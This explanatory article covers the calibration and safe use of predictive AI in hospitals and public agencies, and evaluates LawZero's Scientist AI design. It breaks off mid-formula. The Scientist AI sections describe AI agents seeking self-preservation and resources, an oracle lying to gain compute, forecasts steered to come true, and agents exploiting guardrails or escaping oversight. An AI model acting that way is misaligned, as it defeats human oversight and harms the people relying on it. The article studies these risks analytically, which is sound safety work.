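# Whether predictive AI that states its own uncertainty can be used safely in medicine and public governance

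## What a predictive system does and what could make it unsafe

A predictive AI system estimates something that people do not yet know, such as whether a patient is developing an infection or whether a defendant will return to court. Its output may be a probability, a score, a range or a short list of possible answers. The system takes no action itself, and some writers call it non-agentic. When a person uses the output to make a decision, the arrangement is called decision support. ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, defines predictive decision support in medicine broadly, as technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. This definition covers both short regression formulas and neural networks that read scans.

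In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic health records, up from 66% a year earlier, according to a survey that ONC analysed. Of those hospitals, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some of their models, and another 15% did not know whether they had.

An AI agent, by contrast, senses its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals, according to the standard definition reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026). *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives simple examples of actions, such as fetching information from a website or clicking a button for a user. A predictive system and an agent may use the same model. Software that shows a nurse an estimate of sepsis risk is decision support, but it would stop being decision support if it used that estimate to order antibiotics without asking anyone.

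Typical uses of predictive systems range from hospital alerts to forecasts of armed conflict. The Epic Sepsis Model, built into a widely used hospital records system, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a level chosen by the health system (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). ADNEX, a diagnostic model, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative and an advanced operation (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). In Pennsylvania, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* gives call screeners a risk score when someone reports suspected child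 abuse or neglect, and the screeners decide whether to open an investigation. In US courts, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) turns nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record into scores for missing court and for new arrests before trial (APPR, *How the PSA Works*). PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, and Uppsala University publish monthly machine-learning forecasts of armed conflict up to three years ahead for governments and aid organisations.

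These systems do not treat, jail or investigate anybody themselves, but a wrong estimate can still send a healthy woman to major surgery or a sick man home. This can happen even when a system has no goals, which some AI safety researchers regard as a protection in itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates the prediction from the decision an institution makes with it and from the outcome for the person. It notes that systems with accurate models sometimes fail to improve anyone's health, schooling or employment. Safety therefore depends on whether the probability is right on average, whether it is right in this hospital or county and for this person, whether the reader uses it well, and whether the resulting action helps.

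### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases it puts at 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out positive. Formally, P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every value p that the model gives, where p̂ is the model's probability and Y equals 1 when the event happens. Discrimination is how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, whether or not the probabilities themselves are accurate. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who had the event than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

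Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hospital patients will develop sepsis. A graded model gives 100 of the patients a 20% risk, 400 a 5% risk and 500 a 2% risk. If 20 of the first 100 develop sepsis, the 20% estimate was right. If 40 do, it was far too low, and if 5 do, it was far too high. Even when the true risk is 20%, chance means the count will usually fall anywhere between 12 and 28, so 100 patients are too few to tell a 20% risk from a 25% one. The table compares this model with two others.

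| Model | Stated risk | Patients | Develop sepsis | Observed rate | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.72 |
| | 5% | 400 | 20 | 5% | |
| | 2% | 500 | 10 | 2% | |
| Perfect ranking | 20% | 50 | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |
| | 10% | 950 | 0 | 0% | |
| Flat | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 0.50 |

The model with perfect ranking gives a 20% risk to the 50 patients who will develop sepsis and a 10% risk to the 950 who won't. It ranks every future sepsis patient above every other patient, but both probabilities are wrong, and together they predict 105 cases instead of 50. A doctor who treats patients with a stated risk of 25% or above would treat nobody, and lowering the threshold to 10% would mean treating all 1,000. The flat model gives everyone the average risk of 5%, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which patients to check first.

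Real models can go wrong in the same way. In 894 women with ovarian tumours, the ADNEX model had an AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC. But a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then receive a risk estimate below 1% and advice against advanced surgery.

Such errors matter once somebody sets a threshold, the probability above which staff raise an alert or take an action. Where to set it depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test of two models of ten-year heart risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the customary threshold of 20%, QRISK2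 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing a model on ranking alone would therefore favour NICE Framingham and lead to overtreatment.

A forecast that gives a range of values can be checked in a similar way. CBO (2026), from the budget office of the US Congress, gave a roughly two-thirds chance that economic growth in 2026 would be between 0.5% and 3.9%. If the office estimates its uncertainty accurately, about two-thirds of the ranges to which it assigns that probability will contain the true figure.

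Many scores are not probabilities. The Epic model's scale runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The PSA converts its points into two scales from 1 to 6 and a flag for violence. Such scores can rank people well, but to learn what risk a score implies, someone has to count how often the event followed that score in the past.

The event being predicted also matters. In 2019, Allegheny County described its score as predicting a child's later placement in foster care, but it now describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. Child-welfare officials and courts help decide placements, and they never learn of some harm, so a perfectly calibrated probability of placement could still be a poor guide to harm. Pretrial scores have the same problem because they predict arrests, not offences.

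### The right number here, for this person

A model's risk estimate can be right for a group but wrong for most of its members. For example, half of the 100 patients to whom the graded model gave a 20% risk of sepsis might be over 70. If 15 of the older patients and 5 of the younger ones develop sepsis, the total is still 20, so the model is still calibrated. But the risk was 30% for the older patients and 10% for the younger ones.

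Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. Weak calibration also requires that predictions be neither too extreme nor too close to the average. Moderate calibration, the property in the formula above, requires that the event rate match the prediction at each stated level of risk. Strong calibration requires this match for every possible combination of patient characteristics, which they call utopian. A predicted probability therefore describes people who resemble the patient in the characteristics the model uses. A doctor may know something else that matters about the patient, which is one reason to leave the decision with a person.

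A model's accuracy can also depend on where it is used. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build a model and the cases it is later used on, such as an older population, a rarer disease, or a laboratory that measures things differently. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, where the rate of sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. The alert score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each system had already adjusted the model to its own past patients. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. The model's maker says 731 hospitals use this version, so a single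 published accuracy figure could mislead many of them.

### What the reader does with it

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right. Anything that makes people trust a system more, whether or not its output is right, will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Both are easy to identify when a system names a diagnosis that later proves true or false, but harder to identify when it gives a probability. If a patient with a 20% risk falls ill, that does not show that the figure was wrong, and a doctor who took 20% to mean "probably fine, no need to check" has misread a correct number.

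Research on whether AI helps clinicians make better decisions has had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found some, though inconsistent, evidence that experienced clinicians benefit less from AI than novices do. It also found that some ways of increasing trust led clinicians to accept bad recommendations along with good ones. The review urges researchers to aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians rely on AI advice only when the advice warrants it.

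People also commonly reject a system's advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending an employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. This counts as under-reliance only if the recommendations were better than the caseworkers' own choices, which is hard to test when the recommendations are rarely followed.

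False alarms give staff a good reason to ignore alerts. Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays without showing its output to clinicians. At the threshold score the company suggested for a first evaluation, the model would have produced about six false alerts for every true one if each stay counted once. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a clinician on the ward experiences, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who reasonably learns to dismiss such alerts will sooner or later dismiss a true one. Because no one saw the alerts, the study shows only the burden they would place on staff, not how staff would respond.

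Researchers often study how people respond to a system's advice through vignette studies, in which participants decide on written cases instead of live ones. The researchers know the correct answers and can deliberately give wrong advice, which would be indefensible on a ward, then measure over-reliance directly by counting how many participants follow it. But the participants have no queue of patients and no history with the system, and nobody is hurt if they are careless, so the size of an effect in the study may be a poor guide to its size in a hospital.

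### Whether the action helps

A trial that measures real outcomes randomly assigns patients, wards or offices to have the system or go without it, then records what happens to people. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews one such trial, of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. With an early-warning flag in patients' records and an automatic message to a pharmacist, the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital, out of 28, rose from 22.5 to 24.1. This kind of evidence bears most directly on safety, although the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the prediction and how much from the pharmacist. A second trial in the same review, at a Thai hospital, found that an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.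 That result measures the speed of care and does not by itself show that the patients did better.

Results outside medicine vary just as much. Liu and colleagues report a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. They also report that an observational study of Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts suggested weak effects or none. The study designs differ too much for a clean comparison, but the Georgia programme included advising, and a warning does little for a student who gets no help.

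Even a flawless forecast may direct help badly, because the people at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most from help. Let Y(0) be a person's outcome without the intervention and Y(1) the outcome with it. A risk model ranks people by the expected value of Y(0), whereas the benefit of acting is the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0). Suppose a support programme has one place and would lower one tenant's risk of homelessness from 60% to 58% or another's from 30% to 15%. Ranking by risk gives the place to the first tenant, for a reduction of 2 percentage points instead of 15. An agency may still decide to put the neediest first, and Liu and colleagues accept that aim as legitimate if the agency makes the choice openly.

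Sometimes outsiders cannot find out whether acting on a prediction did any good. PRIO (2026) names the British and German governments among the users of its conflict forecasts. Anyone can compare those forecasts with the deaths that follow, but PRIO says that, because of political sensitivities, its researchers seldom learn what the governments do with the forecasts.

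## The argument that an AI without goals is safe

Some AI safety researchers think that even a very capable AI would be safe if it only made predictions and had no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has developed this idea into a design called Scientist AI. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026, gave a formal version and set out conditions under which training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

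Both papers start from the danger of AI agents. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both make the goal easier to reach. Bengio and colleagues think developers create such goals by accident. A language model learns to imitate text by people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and is then rewarded for answers that people like. This training may produce "implicit agency", or goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. Scientist AI would explain and predict instead of pursuing goals. The 2025 paper proposes using it to speed up research in fields such as healthcare, check the actions of AI agents, and help design more powerful AI.

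*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. An ordinary hospital risk score already has few affordances, and if it was trained only to fit past records, it has no goals in their sense. But their definition is strict enough that a classifier has a preference if its developer counts errors on one class double. A sepsis model trained to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm would therefore be slightly goal-directed, although nobody would expect it to scheme.

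The idea is older than LawZero. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "oracle AI", which only answers questions. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which would show people their options, as map software shows routes, and leave the choice to them. Critics replied that anyone could turn an oracle into an agent by asking which action would achieve a goal and then taking it. They also expected agents to become more capable than oracles, because agents can run experiments. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described another flaw in earlier proposals, which is that an oracle rewarded for being right in the long run might lie to obtain more computing power, or kill everyone to make the world easier to predict. Much of the earlier work was about containing a superintelligence that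 might already have goals, whereas LawZero wants to train a system that never acquires any.

### From training text to a guarded answer

The process begins with contextualization, LawZero's term for sorting the training text. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system treats direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts. It records everything else as a "communication act", meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, the record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth is true, even though his claim is false. In a hospital, a blood test result would be a measurement, while a doctor's note that a patient has pneumonia would be a communication act. Whether the patient has pneumonia would be a latent variable, something unobserved whose probability the system has to infer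 from the note and the other evidence.

Training on contextualized text is meant to let a model learn from human writing without imitating it. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, while a model trained this way would learn more about the people making them.

The central neural network, the Predictor, takes a statement and gives the probability that it is true. LawZero gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an answer of 0.05. Training should bring these answers close to the Bayesian posterior. Bayesian reasoning starts with a prior, which is a probability for each theory before seeing the data, and then updates it according to how well the theory predicted the data:

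P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

The posterior probability of a statement is the average of the probabilities it has under each theory, weighted by the theories' updated probabilities. Suppose two theories about a drug start out equally likely, and the trial data are ten times as probable under the first as under the second. The first theory now has a probability of 10/11 and the second 1/11. If a new patient has an 80% chance of recovery under the first theory and 20% under the second, the posterior probability of recovery is about 75%. Scientist AI would do this with every causal theory that can be written as a computer program, and would give shorter programs a higher prior probability.

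No computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The Predictor is therefore trained to reduce a loss, a measure of error that reaches zero only when its answers equal the posterior. More computing power should bring the answers closer to it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data, and not on the effects the answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because its probabilities will match the frequencies a hospital observes only if the data and the prior are good enough.

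Another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that would help answer a question, such as the steps of a possible proof or the likely causes of a symptom. The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages over several sets of them. The system can also show the statements to the user as its reasons. Fornasiere and colleagues say the Explainer need not be trustworthy, because the Predictor checks its proposals. During training, whenever a source has made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The Predictor therefore has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, even in subjects such as history, where most of the evidence is what people have said. In their 2026 paper, the researchers assume that this will teach the Predictor to distinguish what is true from what people say in such subjects, and they leave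 testing this to future work.

Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release the answer. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two on a log-odds scale:

added risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

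If the added risk reaches a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. The Predictor and this rule make up the guardrailed predictor. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55% but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no number.

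The same rise in risk can add less on the log-odds scale when the harm is already common. A rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, while a rise from 30% to 31% adds 0.05, although each means one more person harmed in every hundred. A hospital that used such a rule for its sickest patients would therefore need a much lower threshold. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests accounting for uncertainty in the harm estimate by giving the guardrail a range of probabilities. The guardrail would then release the answer, abstain or defer depending on the highest probability in the range.

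### Training that ignores consequences

A forecaster who can influence events may be tempted to make a forecast come true. LawZero imagines a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game. An AI system could learn to do the same if its training rewarded forecasts that came true after people had seen them.

Consequence-invariant training is supposed to remove this incentive. The loss measures only how well the Predictor accounts for a fixed dataset. Training may not reward, penalise or select a version of the Predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers. Developers therefore cannot use reinforcement learning on real-world results, or choose between saved versions by their accuracy after release. They may still add later events to a new dataset as ordinary records and train again.

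The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own forecasts. It treats a released forecast as set from outside and estimates what would happen if the system announced a given number. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if announced, for example when voters back whichever candidate is forecast to win. The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, then chooses between them, and it must follow explicit rules that can be audited.

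The formal definition of consequence invariance uses reshufflings of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart in the same way. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the forecasts. If a consequence-invariant predictor pushes the number towards +5 on one side of zero, it must push it equally hard towards −5 on the other, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point. It could steer the number to zero, because mirroring the line leaves zero where it is. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. They also say that consequence invariance is hard to check by watching a system's behaviour.

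The rule fits poorly with medical practice. If a hospital tests two versions of a predictor in a randomised trial and keeps the one whose patients do better, it is selecting the predictor by the results of deployment, which the proposal forbids. This hardly matters for a small sepsis model. But if developers repeatedly selected a very capable predictor this way, they would bring back the pressure towards steering that consequence-invariant training is meant to remove. They could still run trials, but could not use the results to choose between versions.

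### The safety bound

Without any reward for steering, training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. Their theorem says that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

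Among randomly initialised networks, R is the largest share that is dangerous at any level of loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The case for a small R is that serious harms, such as an AI escaping human oversight, would require many false reassurances that fit together. In one example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 users, which would require an error in each user's 100 critical exchanges with the chatbot. Suppose that one in a hundred predictors at a given loss would make any particular one of these 10,000 errors. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

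The paper describes this figure as only illustrative and says the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, however, the figure can be very different. Neural networks often make the same mistake on similar cases, and one that misses the danger in a certain kind of message may miss it for every user. If a single blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be one in a hundred. The paper acknowledges the general problem that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

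The argument that C is small rests on consequence-invariance. Training gets no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it could favour them only if harmfulness happened to be linked to something training does measure, such as accuracy. Nobody has measured R or C, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could disprove the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove it. The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends mostly on the assumptions that R and C are small. It also needs the ideal posterior to be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, because many answers that are acceptable one by one could add up to harm.

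### Can a predictor be an agent?

Critics of the 2025 paper think it draws too sharp a line between predicting and acting. For example, a classifier that grades chess moves by quality becomes a chess player if someone relabels its outputs as "moves" and a program plays the one with the highest grade, even though nothing inside the classifier has changed.

LawZero's researchers accept part of this. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained only to fit its observations has no goal, but that the code around a model can supply one. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that a whole system may be an agent even if its Predictor is not. They want to avoid a goal hidden in the network's weights. In the chess program, the instruction to play the best move is in code that anyone can read. A hospital that let a sepsis score order antibiotics would also have built an agent, but its staff would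 have chosen the goal and could inspect it. This reply is weaker if the training labels come from a system that already has a goal. For example, a classifier trained on a strong chess engine's grades would learn a great deal about how to win.

Bengio now hopes to build agents from the Predictor, though the formal argument does not cover them. He told 80,000 Hours that an agent could choose actions by using the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. An agent trained separately from the guardrail might learn to exploit its mistakes, so he would train the two together.

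Another objection is that an AI's model of the world may include the AI itself. A sufficiently capable predictor could form hypotheses about what it is and how people use its answers. Its errors about the world might then work like persistent goals, even if nobody had given it any.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model an agent, or forecast the effects of its own answers, without preferring any outcome. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes long plans harder. A hidden goal would either show up in the Explainer's reasons or distort many safety estimates, and training penalises such distortions. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that the check could miss these. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers about what would follow from a different forecast remains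 an open problem. These replies give reasons to expect less agency from this kind of training than from reinforcement learning, but only experiments on capable models could show how much less.

Those experiments have barely begun. The 2026 paper gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm, and it reports no trained Predictor. None of the papers on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reports one either, although the page omits the formal paper and may be missing others. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training a model from scratch, and that fine-tuning an existing one would lose them. He plans to try both, using models of fewer than 10 billion parameters for the training from scratch. According to Be Giant's November 2026 magazine article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

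### Harms outside the argument

Even if every assumption held, the argument would cover only goals that arise inside the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the formal paper, says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. In the formal paper, honest mistakes include those caused by too little data or computing power. The paper also measures safety against the posterior, which reflects what the data can reveal, rather than against the truth.

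Many harms in clinics and public agencies fall into these excluded categories. The Epic sepsis model's scores differed between Michigan and Atlanta, and NICE Framingham overestimated heart risk, but neither problem was caused by a hidden goal. A Scientist AI with too little data about the local patients could make similar errors.

Allegheny County's difficulty in measuring harm to children shows why it matters what the data can reveal. Contextualization might help a little, because it would record a foster placement as a court's decision and leave the system to infer whether the child was harmed. But if nobody reports a certain kind of abuse and no other record is relevant to it, the posterior will stay close to the prior. The guardrail would not catch the problem either, because it relies on the same network as the answer and is affected by the same gap in the data.

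The safety bound deals with harms that are too complicated to happen by chance, but a single error can kill a hospital patient without any coordination between errors. For example, a patient with sepsis who gets a risk estimate of 2% may be sent home and die. A proof that dangerous predictors are rare would not show how often such errors happen.

Accurate predictions can also serve harmful purposes. An insurer could use forecasts of illness to turn away the people who most need cover. But since the Predictor is supposed to estimate the effects of interventions, a housing agency with good enough data could use it to estimate which tenants would benefit most from support.

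The guardrail also depends on withholding an answer being the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis wherever abstaining carries its own risks. It does in hospitals, where a missing sepsis warning can delay antibiotics and clinicians may take silence as reassurance. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls. In a hospital, that would include checking the Predictor's probabilities against local patients' outcomes, as with any other risk model.

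## How a model's stated probability is produced, tested and corrected

A neural network that classifies brain scans does not start with probabilities. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a fixed formula converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The usual formula is the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for answer k. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three types of tumour become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With only two answers, the probability of one depends only on z, its score minus the other's, and is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

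The formula does not ensure that these probabilities match how often the network is right. If every score doubled, to 4, 2 and 0, the answers would stay in the same order, but the first answer's probability would rise to 87%. Training tends to push scores in this direction because it rewards a probability close to 1 for the correct answer in each training case. In a large network, the scores can keep growing after accuracy on new cases has stopped improving. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that modern deep networks can end up overconfident however good their training objective is.

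### Chance and lack of knowledge

A model may give a patient a 50% risk because half of all similar patients fall ill, or because its training data contained hardly any similar patients. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, including biological variation and measurement noise, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or an inadequate model, and more data can reduce it. If the uncertainty is epistemic, a doctor has reason to order another test or ask a specialist, but if it is aleatoric, the doctor can only manage the risk. Most clinical AI systems merge the two into one score.

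In principle, developers could capture epistemic uncertainty with the same Bayesian averaging as Scientist AI, over networks instead of theories. This takes too much computing for large networks, so they approximate it. In an ensemble, they train several networks from different random starting points, average the predictions and measure how much they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computing because it needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to stop it memorising the data. In Monte Carlo dropout, developers keep dropout on after training and run the same scan through the network many times. Each run uses a slightly different network, so the spread of the answers is a rough approximation of the spread under Bayesian averaging.

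For a yes-or-no outcome, the total uncertainty splits neatly. If network m gives probability p_m and the average is p̄, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_m(1 − p_m) + variance of p_m

The first term on the right estimates the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. If five networks all give a patient 50%, the terms are 0.25 and 0. If they give 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%, the average is still 50%, but the terms are about 0.12 and 0.13, so about half the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks.

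Agreement between networks is weaker evidence, because five networks that learned from the same records of adults may estimate the same wrong risk for a child. The spread of predictions from dropout also depends on how many units the developer chooses to switch off. Neither method guarantees that the average prediction matches observed frequencies, so developers still have to compare it with outcomes.

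### Testing probabilities against outcomes

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients one of three risks, and 80 of them fall ill.

| Stated risk | Patients | Fell ill | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate against the stated risk. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the first point lies above the diagonal and the last below it. This pattern is typical of overconfidence, in which the low stated risks are too low and the high ones too high.

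Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |stated_b − observed_b| = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08

The ECE depends on how patients are grouped into bins. If all 200 patients went into one bin, the average stated risk would be 38% and the observed rate 40%, so the ECE would be only 0.02. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models' confidence, uses ten bins of equal width and warns that its results are sensitive to that choice. The ECE is also affected by chance variation in the observed rates, especially in small samples. Because it ignores the direction of each gap, these chance errors add up instead of cancelling, so even a perfectly calibrated model usually has an ECE above zero.

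The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For the 200 patients it is 0.202. When everyone in a bin has the same stated risk, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0095 − 0.0475 + 0.24

Reliability is the weighted average of the squared gaps in the table, so lower values are better. Resolution measures how far the observed rates in the bins differ from the overall rate of 40%, so it rises when the model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Uncertainty, here 0.4 × 0.6, depends only on how common the illness is.

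A model that gave all 200 patients a 40% risk would have an ECE of zero, better than the model in the table. But it would also have zero resolution and a worse Brier score, 0.24. ECE can also be misleading for rare diseases. If a disease affects 1% of patients and a model gives everyone a 0.1% risk, the ECE is only 0.009, even though the stated risk is a tenth of the actual rate.

Many studies of classifiers and language models test a different probability, the model's confidence that its chosen answer is correct. A model that gives a 10% chance of cancer has 90% confidence in the answer "no cancer". Tang and Chen (2026) stress in *OmniMed-Jev* that such confidence is not the probability that a disease is present. The calibration errors in the rest of this section concern confidence in an answer, so they do not directly measure the accuracy of a patient's stated risk.

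### Correcting overconfidence

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Developers choose T on cases that the network did not train on, usually by maximising the likelihood of the observed outcomes. In the two-answer case, the correction divides the log-odds by T:

logit(corrected p) = logit(p) / T

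For the 200 patients, the best-fitting temperature is 1.69. It raises a predicted risk of 10% to 21%, leaves 50% unchanged and lowers 90% to 79%. The ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.014 and the Brier score from 0.202 to 0.193. The correction keeps the patients in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUROC and the resolution do not change. With three or more possible answers, the model's first choice for each patient also stays the same, although the order of patients by confidence can shift slightly.

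Temperature scaling cannot repair every error. It always moves probabilities towards or away from 50%. If a heart-risk model overestimates everybody's risk, as NICE Framingham did, a temperature above 1 would turn a 20% risk that is already too high into an even higher one. Platt scaling adds a shift to handle such cases:

logit(corrected p) = a × logit(p) + b

Platt scaling also preserves the ranking as long as a is positive. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted it to 22 combinations of model and task, and a was positive every time.

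Image classifiers often need only a mild correction. *DUET-Net* describes a network that classifies brain tumours on MRI scans. Its best temperatures on three datasets were between 1.28 and 1.48, and scaling cut the ECE from 0.041 to 0.013, from 0.072 to 0.023 and from 0.046 to 0.014. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* tested how well three networks, MedSigLIP, RETFound and EfficientNet-B0, detect diabetic eye damage in photographs of the retina. On the development data, their ECEs were already between 0.015 and 0.024, and scaling lowered each by at most 0.003. On photographs from another collection, all three were overconfident by roughly 5 to 15 percentage points across most of the range, so their low ECEs on the development data were a poor guide to their error elsewhere.

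### Groups and individual patients

Two calibrated models can give the same patient very different risks. Consider a hypothetical group of 400 patients, with 100 in each combination of age group and level of blood lactate, a substance that often rises in sepsis.

| | High lactate | Normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 50 of 100 develop sepsis | 10 of 100 |
| Younger patients | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

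A model that uses only age assigns older patients a 30% risk and younger patients 6%. One that uses only lactate assigns 30% to patients with high lactate and 6% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated and have the same AUROC. But an older patient with normal lactate has a 30% risk according to the age model and 6% according to the lactate model, so a clinician using a 20% threshold would act on the first estimate but not on the second.

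More data can help in this case by showing that 10% of patients with both characteristics develop sepsis, which means both models were wrong about that group. A third characteristic might split the group again, into patients at 3% and 17%, and so on until no other patient is similar enough to count. Calibration cannot verify an individual patient's true risk, because each patient either develops sepsis or does not, and that single outcome could occur whether the risk was 6%, 10% or 30%.

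Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a more modest aim. Developers list the groups they care about, which may overlap, and require the probabilities to be right within each of them. For a tolerance α, this means

|P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p, patient in G) − p| ≤ α

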